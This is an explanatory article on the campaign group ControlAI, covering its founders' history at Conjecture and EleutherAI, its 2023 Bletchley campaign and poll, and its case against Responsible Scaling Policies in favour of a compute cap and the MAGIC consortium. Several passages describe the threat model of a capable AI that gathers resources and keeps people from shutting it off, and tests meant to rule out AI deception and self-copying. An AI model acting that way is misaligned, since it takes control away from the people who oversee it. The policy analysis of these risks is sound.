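# ControlAI: its founding, its leaders and its turn to a ban on superintelligence

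## Conjecture and the AI debate of 2023

ControlAI is a nonprofit campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Andrea Miotti founded it in London in October 2023 and is still its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US (a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely), and it has written draft bills for both countries. A British parliamentarian introduced one of its drafts in September 2026. That month, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked bills in the two countries to a growing fear of systems escaping human control. People who share that fear still disagree about the group's past. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a critic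 accused its leaders of being "consistently deceptive" and of deliberately blurring existential risk from AI with other matters. Miotti replied in 2026 with a list of speeches, articles and testimony going back to 2023, and asked for examples with sources. It is also debatable how much the group's campaigns have achieved, since governments and other groups were working on the same laws.

### The terms of the argument

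Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), goes well beyond that. The border between the two is vague, which becomes a practical problem when lawmakers have to define what they are banning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill now before the US Congress, defines superintelligence as systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which, read literally, includes AGI. Its alternative test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

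Extinction risk, in this debate, is the possibility that AI beyond human control causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A very capable system whose goal differed somewhat from ours would therefore have reason, even without malice, to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, and if it were capable enough, it would succeed. ControlAI bases its case on the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans. A sceptic can answer that such AI is a long way off, or that control methods will improve along with the systems, and the case for a ban depends on both objections being wrong.

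Connor Leahy co-founded and ran Conjecture, a London company. In *Conjecture*, an anniversary post about the company, Leahy (2024) wrote that no one had any solution yet to alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He distinguished alignment from a smaller problem he called control, which is to build systems whose limits people know and which do exactly what people tell them and nothing more.

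Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and is a rough measure of the model's scale. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical settings) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 20 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 6 × 10²² FLOP. This measure appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. According to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in The Standard, the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for an "advanced" system, roughly 170 times the figure in the example. However, compute doesn't measure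 a model's ability directly, and as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model.

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a company's voluntary commitment to make further AI development depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a stated threshold, the company undertakes to add safeguards before continuing, or to stop. Anthropic, a US AI developer, published the first RSP in September 2023. A company with an RSP sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the rules. ControlAI made RSPs the target of its first campaign.

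### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

The people who later shaped ControlAI first encountered these questions while building AI. Leahy now leads the group's work in the US, and Gabriel Alfour, another of Conjecture's founders, is a co-author of its current strategy. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, argues that averting extinction requires an international ban on superintelligence. Leahy in particular had started from nearly the opposite position, that giving more people access to AI would make it safer.

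In 2019, as an undergraduate, Leahy tried to reproduce GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from text to predict the next word) that OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. His copy performed worse than the original. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), by two anonymous writers, gives the most detailed outside account of the attempt. It compares the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Leahy's copy scored 43.79 on a standard test, against 18.34 for the GPT-2 model it was meant to match and 29.41 for the smallest model in the GPT-2 series. He admitted publicly that his evaluation code was faulty and that he had let training data mix with test data. He had planned to publish the full model, but others talked him out of it. He eventually released it in November 2019, a week after OpenAI released its own.

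A year later Leahy and Sid Black helped to found EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who built large language models and gave them away. Conjecture's *Our Story* credits the collective with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, at the time the largest open-source releases of their kind. The safety argument for giving the models away was that some important research requires studying a large trained model, and few people outside the big companies had one. Researchers did use the models this way, but anyone else could use them too. According to the anonymous critics, Dan Hendrycks, who later founded the Center for AI Safety, privately warned the group that an open-source collective would be hard to control. The critics also say that EleutherAI sped up the race it worried about, because the founder of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, recruited much of his first team there.

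Conjecture says Leahy, Black and Alfour founded it in March 2022. The critics say it was founded in late 2021, with four employees. The break with EleutherAI was more a change of policy than of people, since most of the founders and early staff had been EleutherAI volunteers, according to *Conjecture*, a July 2022 reference entry on the EA Forum. Alfour, the exception, came from cryptocurrency, where he had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that worked on the core software of the Tezos network. The critics thought he had the most relevant experience of the founders in running a growing organisation. In July 2022, five months after EleutherAI had publicly released a 20-billion-parameter model, Leahy published a secrecy policy for Conjecture that the critics rank among the most restrictive at any AI company. It kept projects apart from one another and gave only Leahy access to all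 of them. The critics consider his shifts on openness inconsistent, though they also call his arguments for releasing the earlier models plausible.

### What Conjecture worked on, and who paid

The company's first research programme had three strands: interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer; conceptual work on alignment; and the study of how a young field can tell good research from bad. Its best-received product was probably "simulator theory", by two people writing as janus. They proposed that a large language model is best thought of as simulating many possible speakers rather than as a single agent with its own views. Conjecture also ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers, which seems not to have met its goals, judging by its organiser's retrospective.

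By the end of 2022 Conjecture had switched to Cognitive Emulation, a plan for powerful AI that stays bounded and controllable because it reasons in human-like steps. Several interpretability researchers left after the change, and Leahy later described the early period as "many months of dead ends". The new method was to split a task into small blocks, make a hybrid of language model and ordinary software perform each block reliably, and then assemble larger tasks from blocks that people could inspect. Leahy conceded that such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but promised that it would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. Conjecture kept many details secret, so outsiders could not judge whether the plan would scale, and critics doubted that it would.

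Conjecture was a business that raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capital. The backers it named included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. As the critics understood it, the founders held most of the voting shares and investors owned about a third of the company. Conjecture had tried to raise a further round from investors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, but had largely failed. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription service, and the critics estimated that about a third of the staff, then at least 22 people, were working on products. They saw a tension in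 this, because a company that needs revenue from language models has a reason to make them more capable, whatever it thinks about the danger.

### Miotti and the turn to politics

Miotti's role at the company was political. The Org's *Andrea Miotti*, an entry in a business directory, lists him as head of strategy and governance from June 2022. Before that, it lists nine months as a technology policy consultant in Brussels with BCW, a communications and lobbying firm, and earlier work as an economics and Asia editor covering elections. Directory entries are not strong evidence, and his official biography, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, covers only his work for that group. His writing on LessWrong fits the directory's account. He published a series there, "2022 Conjecture AI Discussions", from a project in which the company argued with outside researchers about exactly where they disagreed. In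 one exchange, in December 2022, Alfour debated alignment with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities.

In 2023 Miotti took the argument to a general audience with an article for TIME in which, by his own summary, he argued that preventing existential risk from AI needs strong international coordination. With Jason Hausenloy he proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international body that would take over the most advanced AI development. Meanwhile, Leahy met British policymakers and gave interviews, and in September he spoke at the House of Lords about extinction risk from AGI.

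In a June 2023 reply to the anonymous critique, Conjecture's executives explained why a research company put so much effort into politics. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because markets or investors demanded it, and that AGI had always been their aim. If that is right, neither a safer design from a small competitor nor slightly less competition would change their course. Since nobody had solved alignment, the executives thought the reasonable thing for any developer to do was stop. They wrote that anyone who cared about curtailing the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the organisations trying to build it.

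That was four months before ControlAI's launch and more than a year before the group made a ban its single aim, so its founders had the idea early. It is also relevant to the charge of deception, because a reader in mid-2023 could find Conjecture's leadership explicitly calling for a ban on superintelligence, although this does not settle how candid the later campaigns were about it.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. The founders of an AI company may well want AGI for its own sake and still need investors who expect a return, so the need for money would partly determine how fast the company moves. Conjecture had not given up on research either. In February 2024 Leahy wrote that the company had never been so certain that it had a path forward, and the company kept working on Cognitive Emulation until he wound it down in 2026.

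### How other researchers saw the founders

The critique that drew this reply appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, on 12 June 2023. Its two authors were a technical AI safety researcher and a non-technical member of the community. They judged Conjecture's research to be below the standard of an average machine learning conference paper, advised people not to work there, and raised concerns about Leahy's trustworthiness. They said they had heard that he told funders what they wanted to hear, that Conjecture overstated its standing among safety researchers when dealing with government, and that its outreach was reducing policymakers' goodwill toward the field.

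Conjecture's executives called the document a "hit piece". They agreed that their research output had been weak, which they had already said in public, but objected that references to private conversations gave them nothing specific to answer. They also claimed that most of the content came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. The critics denied this and said over 90% of it came from public information and their own impressions. The executives saw the quarrel as a disagreement about strategy. In their view, Conjecture had attacked effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area for funding and supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and its independence was now being described as a character flaw.

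Some parts of the critique are much better supported than others. Leahy's own published correction supports the account of the GPT-2 episode. The allegations about funders and officials rest on sources the critics would not name, so outsiders cannot check them. The exchange does show that Conjecture's leaders were at odds with a sizeable part of the AI safety community before they had a campaign group, and that critics were already complaining about how they dealt with policymakers.

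### The public debate by the summer of 2023

The subject had become news outside these circles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leahy signed it, and in June Conjecture's executives complained that nobody in the leadership of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had done so.

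The heads of those three companies did sign the next text, a single sentence released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leahy also signed it. The statement contained no specific demands, which is presumably why both people building the technology and people who wanted it stopped could sign it. But it made extinction a respectable topic for ministers and newspapers. Miotti has since claimed that he and his colleagues were essentially the first to raise existential risk systematically in the mainstream media. That seems overstated, since the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in TIME in March 2023.

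On 7 June Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. Governments and AI companies would discuss the most advanced AI systems there, in the country where Miotti and Leahy worked. ControlAI launched in the weeks before the summit.

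## The launch in October 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit

ControlAI launched its first campaign because its organisers feared that the governments meeting at Bletchley Park would endorse Responsible Scaling Policies. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, a later account by ControlAI, lists preventing that endorsement among the group's achievements.

### When the campaign began

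According to that account, the group formed in October 2023 but the campaign ran from November to December, which may explain why some people give November as the founding date. October fits the other evidence better. YouGov polled the public for the group on 18 and 19 October. The group's website was already online on the 18th, according to a comment on Leahy and Alfour's LessWrong post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). And since the summit opened on 1 November, a campaign to influence it had to start earlier.

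ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, "doing business as ControlAI". The company's incorporation date may not be the launch date, because organisers can start campaigning before they register a company or use one they already have. The early website described Miotti as director of "the campaign", which suggests that the people involved first thought of ControlAI as a campaign and only later as an institution.

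### The truck and the online attacks

The most visible part of the launch was a truck with a video screen that circled Parliament Square in London. Eric Neyman, a researcher at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, described it in a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post. He disclosed his conflict of interest and said that Christiano had not asked him to write the comment.

The video introduced Christiano as the man who "Made ChatGPT Possible" and as a government AI adviser. In it, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% and the overall chance of "doom" at 50%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck carried the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The group also posted a clip online of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with distorted colours that reminded Neyman of a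 political attack advert.

The method was to quote the odds that insiders gave and let the public wonder why anyone was allowing them to continue. ControlAI also uses it in writing, saying that all the major AI labs were pushing for scaling policies while admitting that AGI had a 10–25% chance of wiping out humanity. It gives no source for that range and does not distinguish between an estimate by one executive and an admission by every company.

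Christiano was an awkward choice for the video. He did not run an AI company, and the caption about ChatGPT presumably referred to his earlier work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the video was fair because the quotations seemed accurate and it looked like an ordinary news item. But he was bothered that viewers might assume the people on screen agreed with the rest of the campaign. Neyman answered that the organisers should have asked for Christiano's consent even if they meant no attack. He tentatively suggested a rule against going after people in a very public and flashy way unless they are extremely prominent or hold important public office. Such a rule would clearly not protect Altman, but Christiano is a borderline case, particularly as the truck presented him as an adviser to the government.

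A pseudonymous commenter called 307th raised a further objection, arguing that the companies had made the campaigners' job much easier, since the public takes the danger more seriously when the heads of AI companies admit to it. Another commenter, rotatingpaguro, replied that the same companies had pushed the technology forward, and that leading scientists would have become worried anyway once they saw systems this capable. Both could be partly right. Without its opponents' candour in those two clips, the truck would have carried little more than a slogan.

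### The YouGov poll

On 25 October the group published its poll results. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports majority support for every regulation that YouGov put to respondents. The main results were these:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Set up a global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
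| Regulate the creation of AI models | 71% | 9% |
| Limit AI models that people do not currently understand | 69% | 11% |
| Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |
| Prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not given |
| Prevent AI from acquiring superhuman abilities at all | 60% | not given |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by international treaty | 60% | not given |

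74% of respondents wanted policy to prevent AI from "rapidly" becoming superhuman, but only 60% wanted it to prevent superhuman AI altogether. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another group that wanted a pause, lost this distinction when it told its supporters that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, which is closer to the proposition that 60% supported.

Opposition also rose as the proposals came closer to stopping AI development, from 8% against a watchdog to 24% against slowing the technology down. The summary doesn't give the share opposed to the treaty ban, the proposal nearest to what the group campaigns for today.

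This summary from ControlAI omits the sample size and the full wording of the questions, although it links to YouGov's tables. It also misdates the EU referendum to 2017, which doesn't affect the results but suggests haste. A bigger worry is that people who have thought little about a subject tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. On the two most technical questions, about registering training runs and regulating model creation, 18% and 20% said they did not know. ControlAI took it as a good sign that most of the rest agreed despite the difficulty of the questions, but many of them may equally have agreed because regulation sounds prudent.

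A survey that YouGov designed itself and ran on 1–4 December provides a partial check. In a representative sample of 2,082 adults in Great Britain, 60% were not comfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average human, and 26% were. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The unease was therefore real and did not depend on who had paid for the questions. But being uncomfortable with something is a good deal weaker than wanting a treaty against it, so the survey cannot confirm the 60% for a ban, even though the two numbers happen to match.

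### The dispute over anonymity

When the campaign started, its website listed no names. On 24 October, during the campaign, Leahy and Alfour published their post about honesty. Its central claim was that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads others to believe false things, whatever your intentions. They accused people in AI safety of privately thinking that AGI development should stop while publicly promoting milder measures such as RSPs, and Christiano was one of the people they had in mind.

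Neyman then asked them what connection they had to ControlAI. He had noticed that the post and the campaign both focused on RSPs, and that both men had retweeted the group's account when it had few followers. He thought it about 97% likely that at least one of them was connected to the group in a broad sense. The site's "About Us" page changed to read "Andrea Miotti (also working at Conjecture) is director of the campaign". Peter Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that the sentence had not been there on 18 October, and welcomed the change. It is unclear whether Neyman's question prompted it. Neyman later added a note to his comment saying that a Guardian article confirmed Leahy as one of the people responsible.

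Neyman gave three reasons why the people behind such a campaign should identify themselves: anyone trying to change policy should be open to engaging with people who disagree, this matters more when the campaign attacks particular people, and readers needed to know about the link to understand the post.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, disagreed, saying this amounted to a general case against anonymous political speech that criticises opponents. He thought people could have good reasons for speaking anonymously, such as avoiding unfair retaliation, and that others could answer the message without knowing who sent it. He had also understood the post without the missing information. Habryka said he would need a strong reason to expose anonymous people, though he cared about holding people to account for large-scale actions. Neyman partly conceded the point, saying he thought less of the group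 for being anonymous but did not want others to unmask it.

Filan's defence works well for a private person with an unpopular opinion, but less well for this campaign, whose organisers could pay for a truck and a national poll. They also led Conjecture, an AI company, while the campaign was attacking a policy that Anthropic, a much larger AI company, had just introduced. Nothing suggests that commercial rivalry was the motive. But a journalist or a member of parliament would want to know about the organisers' commercial interest before judging the message, and in other areas of lobbying people would expect them to declare it.

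The campaign is also in some tension with the post. By Leahy and Alfour's own definition, a campaign that let people assume it had no ties to an AI company would come close to lying. Filan's objection to that definition would help them. He noted that he takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it in conversation, so people predictably believe something false about him, yet nobody would call this a lie. But his test is whether the audience could reasonably expect to be told, and people do expect to know who is running a political campaign.

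Christiano replied to the accusation that started the thread by saying he did not think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers of AI. He often said that the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and would probably require clearer evidence of risk. Eli Tyre, another commenter, agreed with almost all of the post's content but disputed its framing. Neyman thought that people should accuse others of bad faith only on very strong evidence, because afterward neither side can take the other's words at face value. LessWrong's readers seem to have sided with Christiano, whose short reply scored 133 points against 30 for the post.

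This episode is real but limited evidence for the later charge that ControlAI's leaders are deceptive. They briefly concealed who was speaking, but the slogans on the truck and the results they chose to publicise made it clear that they opposed further scaling.

### What happened at the summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. According to a law firm's summary (Taylor Wessing, 2023), those present included Ursula von der Leyen for the EU, UN secretary-general António Guterres, US vice president Kamala Harris, representatives of China's science ministry, Altman and Elon Musk. The French president and the German chancellor stayed away. Some people also complained that campaign groups were underrepresented, so most of these groups were trying to reach the delegates from outside.

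ControlAI was one of several groups doing so. PauseAI (2023) called a protest at Bletchley Park on the summit's first day and demanded an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Campaign for AI Safety put up a few billboards in London asking for a pause on scaling, and told its supporters that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign there. The Citizens, a British campaign group, bought adverts on websites that delegates were likely to visit. According to its *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads Calling Out Sunak’s Fealty* (2023), the adverts used AI-generated images to accuse the prime minister of letting Twitter, Meta and other platforms set the agenda. Trade unions and others signed a letter that called the summit a lost opportunity dominated by big technology companies. These groups wanted different things, but nearly all of them told the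 government to keep more distance from the companies.

The government's plans for the summit were mixed on scaling, the question that concerned ControlAI. In September Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had set out five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures for organisations to take, joint work on safety research, and examples of AI doing good. None was an endorsement of scaling, but the programme for the first day included a round table on what developers should do to scale responsibly. The government also published a list of 42 safety practices, with "responsible capability scaling" as one of its headings, and asked the leading companies to explain how they would follow them. The biggest companies, including Meta, all published policies in response, though the quality varied a great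 deal.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, 28 countries, including China, and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The declaration does not mention extinction or Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs). It does encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities, which covers much of the purpose of an RSP, but it does not include a promise to stop development.

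Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. South Korea and France agreed to hold further summits, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, was to chair a report on the science. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, concluded that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety, whatever its critics thought.

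### What ControlAI caused

The group claims four achievements from these weeks. The most specific is that it "ensured" the communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies. The Declaration contains no such endorsement, but it is unclear whether ControlAI had anything to do with that. The group offers no earlier draft containing an endorsement and cites no official who says the campaign led to a change.

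Another, simpler explanation is that a declaration that the US, China and more than two dozen other governments all have to sign tends to lose anything contentious or specific. They were unlikely to agree on a kind of company policy that had existed under that name for about a month. The same pressure would explain why the text doesn't mention extinction, which ControlAI very much wanted in it. A campaign strong enough to get the policy removed from the Declaration might also have been expected to get extinction included, but ControlAI's campaign did not.

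The group also says that it "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies, and that Sunak refused to use the term when someone expressly asked him to. The title of the account mentions only *preventing* an endorsement, whereas a government can reverse only a position it has already taken. ControlAI gives no date or transcript for the exchange with Sunak. Even if it happened as described, a politician may avoid a phrase for many reasons, including that it belongs to one company. The government's actions are better evidence than its wording. It asked companies to write down how they would scale responsibly, and published the answers around the summit. That looks more like an endorsement of voluntary company policies than a reversal of one, although ministers also set up a public body to test models.

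The remaining claims are that the group made AI a front-page topic among British journalists, and that the prime minister gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. Sunak spoke about extinction shortly before the summit, while also telling people not to lose sleep over it. But he had announced the summit, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, months before ControlAI existed. The i newspaper reported the group's poll, so the group contributed something to the coverage, but the story was already on the front pages.

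Even so, within weeks of its launch ControlAI had put its objection to RSPs in front of parliament, drawn a public reply from one of the best-known researchers who favoured them, and obtained polling it could use later. It may also have made some officials more cautious about the word "scaling", though that kind of influence is rarely documented. At the time, ControlAI did not treat the Declaration as a victory. It criticised the text for failing to mention extinction and Sunak for leaving the subject out of his closing speech.

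## What ControlAI asked for in 2023

ControlAI set out its proposals in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper for the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park. The paper calls for a single international body for the most advanced AI research, a global ceiling on training compute, and a rule that companies must prove a system safe before they build it. Governments would also be able to shut AI systems down in an emergency, and would practise doing so.

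The current version of *Taking control* is dated 30 September 2025 on its first page and lists Miotti as the only author. The first version lists Miotti and Akash Wasil, both with ControlAI addresses, as equal contributors. It cites a podcast of 26 October 2023 and refers to the summit as a future event, so they must have finished it in the last days of that month. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits both men with the paper and with a draft treaty that accompanied it. Neither version of the paper explains the change in authorship and date. The text is otherwise almost identical, so the later date doesn't mean that ControlAI restated its 2023 programme in 2025.

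Miotti and Wasil claimed that extinction risk comes chiefly from "scaling", by which they meant building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most useful AI research, such as work on cancer detection, does not depend on scaling, so they expected a limit on it to leave most of the field unaffected. Before the Bletchley summit, they also graded its possible outcomes. It would be "adequate" if participants acknowledged extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit scaling, and "insufficient" if they relied on voluntary measures and let scaling continue. The summit was insufficient by that standard, which fits ControlAI's complaints at the time better than its later list of achievements.

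The paper also misreports ControlAI's own poll by leaving the word "rapidly" out of the 74% result, as Campaign for AI Safety did. Miotti and Wasil were more careful about the 10–25% range, which the campaign attributed to all the major labs. They traced it to Dario Amodei, who had given it as the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, not necessarily extinction.

### The case against Responsible Scaling Policies

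When the paper came out, Anthropic was the only big developer with an RSP. METR, a model-testing organisation then called ARC Evals, set out the general framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each level. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, the level that Miotti and Wasil associated with AGI.

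They had five objections, the most basic of which was about the burden of proof. A company with an RSP keeps scaling until tests show that a model is dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries a company must first show that its plans are safe. If the danger is extinction, proof may come too late. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, partly answered this objection in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He argued that for weak models it is enough to show that they could not do great harm even if they tried. Before scaling past models that might be able to take over, a lab would have to show that it understood them well enough to rule out deception. Both sides therefore agreed that the burden should eventually fall on the company, but they disagreed about when it should shift, which depends on whether a dangerous model could appear between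 one round of tests and the next.

Miotti and Wasil did not trust the tests to give that warning. They argued that reliable testing would require a complete list of dangerous capabilities and scenarios and an accurate test for each, and that none of these existed. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) had explained in July that testers prompt a model in many ways but learn only about the abilities that those prompts bring out. In reply, Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model *could* do something if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test whether it *would* try. He thought that careful engineering and some extra training of the model made capability evaluations reliable, but he conceded that nobody knew how to do safety evaluations well. He saw no need for a complete list because he assumed that dangerous abilities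 would develop together, so a test for any of them would give warning. He thought researchers could check this assumption.

Paul Christiano, whom ControlAI had put on its truck, defended RSPs in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%", but called the tests extremely rough. A reader could accept his estimate and still consider the remaining few per cent far too high a risk.

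The paper also objects that the necessary safeguards did not exist. If a test found a model dangerous, nobody had a reliable way to remove the danger, and Anthropic admitted that it did not know what ASL-4 would require. Hubinger wanted companies to leave that part of their policies explicitly empty and not scale past that point until somebody had filled it in, which would push them to move resources from scaling into safety research. But this only works if a company keeps to its rule while that part is still empty.

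The complaint about vague commitments was the weakest of the five. Miotti and Wasil wrote that a company with an RSP need not specify whether it would pause, whom it would inform or how it would manage a dangerous model. That may be true of RSPs in general, but Anthropic had committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the precautions for the next level. Its security goal for ASL-3 was also fairly concrete, since it required that criminals and other non-state groups be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model. Critics could still object that most of the conditions were security measures Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so a pause would last only until the company completed them.

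The defenders conceded a great deal about enforcement. Nobody outside a company could make it keep its word, and the framework let a company break its own policy if the company itself judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Christiano wrote that they were no substitute for regulation. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but found it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible". He still supported RSPs because he expected them to give officials existing practice to build on, which would make effective regulation more likely. Hubinger similarly thought that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest do not.

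Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed ties to Anthropic, was more sympathetic to a halt than either of them. In *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) he described an ideal pause that would also cover chip production and could plausibly last for decades. He still backed RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share his views. So the two sides disagreed less about how dangerous AI was than about how politicians would respond to a partial measure. ControlAI feared that ministers would treat RSPs as enough, while its opponents hoped that ministers would make them law and then tighten them.

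### What became of the policies

By early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post saw no likely path to getting 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time. The commenter noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 requirements, more than a year after publishing its RSP.

Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

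This is good evidence for the enforcement objection. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil had singled out competition as the reason a company would give for breaking its promise, and in 2026 competition became part of the policy itself. The rewrite counts somewhat against their complaint about vague commitments, since the promise Anthropic dropped must have been fairly definite. The defenders had never claimed that promises alone would be enough, but their plan needed governments to make the promises binding before they became hard to keep. No government had done so in this case, so Anthropic was free to drop its promise.

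### One project for the most advanced AI

The main part of ControlAI's alternative was the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Miotti had proposed on 13 October with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis in a paper published as Conjecture research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute.

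Member states would first require cloud companies, which rent out most of the computing power that AI developers use, to block any larger training run. A developer might buy its own chips instead, so members would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that did not join or that broke the rules. The restrictions would cover the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.

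MAGIC would meanwhile experiment with the largest existing models, at about the level of GPT-4, and try to build systems that were equally capable and provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable systems if it succeeded, or stop building and wait for new evidence if it failed. The first products for member states would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine. General-purpose systems that could automate much of the economy might follow later.

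The site would have no connection to the internet, researchers would work in separate compartments, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that such security is possible. The project is an odd example, because Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb.

They acknowledged other difficulties. Putting all the research in one place could slow it down, so they suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Safer designs might perform worse. If a technique for getting more out of a small model leaked, it could make a large one more dangerous. Admitting every country would help the moratorium but make secrets harder to keep. They set aside the question of whether any of this was politically feasible.

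Miotti and Wasil promised "democratic oversight" of MAGIC, but the two papers contain little on who would vote, who would appoint its directors and who could overrule them. An institution with a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world would need such rules. Conjecture also had an interest in the outcome. The MAGIC paper includes Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's own research programme, among its safer designs, and concedes in a footnote that such designs cannot compete with ordinary models that have more compute. A global cap would have protected these designs from that competition. The paper discloses Miotti's affiliation with Conjecture on its first page.

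### The compute cap in numbers

The cap had two thresholds. In the draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), a "danger threshold" would start at 10²¹ FLOP and a "moratorium threshold" at 10²⁴. Conjecture had suggested a similar pair in July. The first two examples below estimate compute by a rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens.

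| Training compute | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | No new restrictions | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens: 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with safeguards that satisfy a regulator | 20 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens: 6 × 10²² |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited outside MAGIC | GPT-4: about 2 × 10²⁵ |

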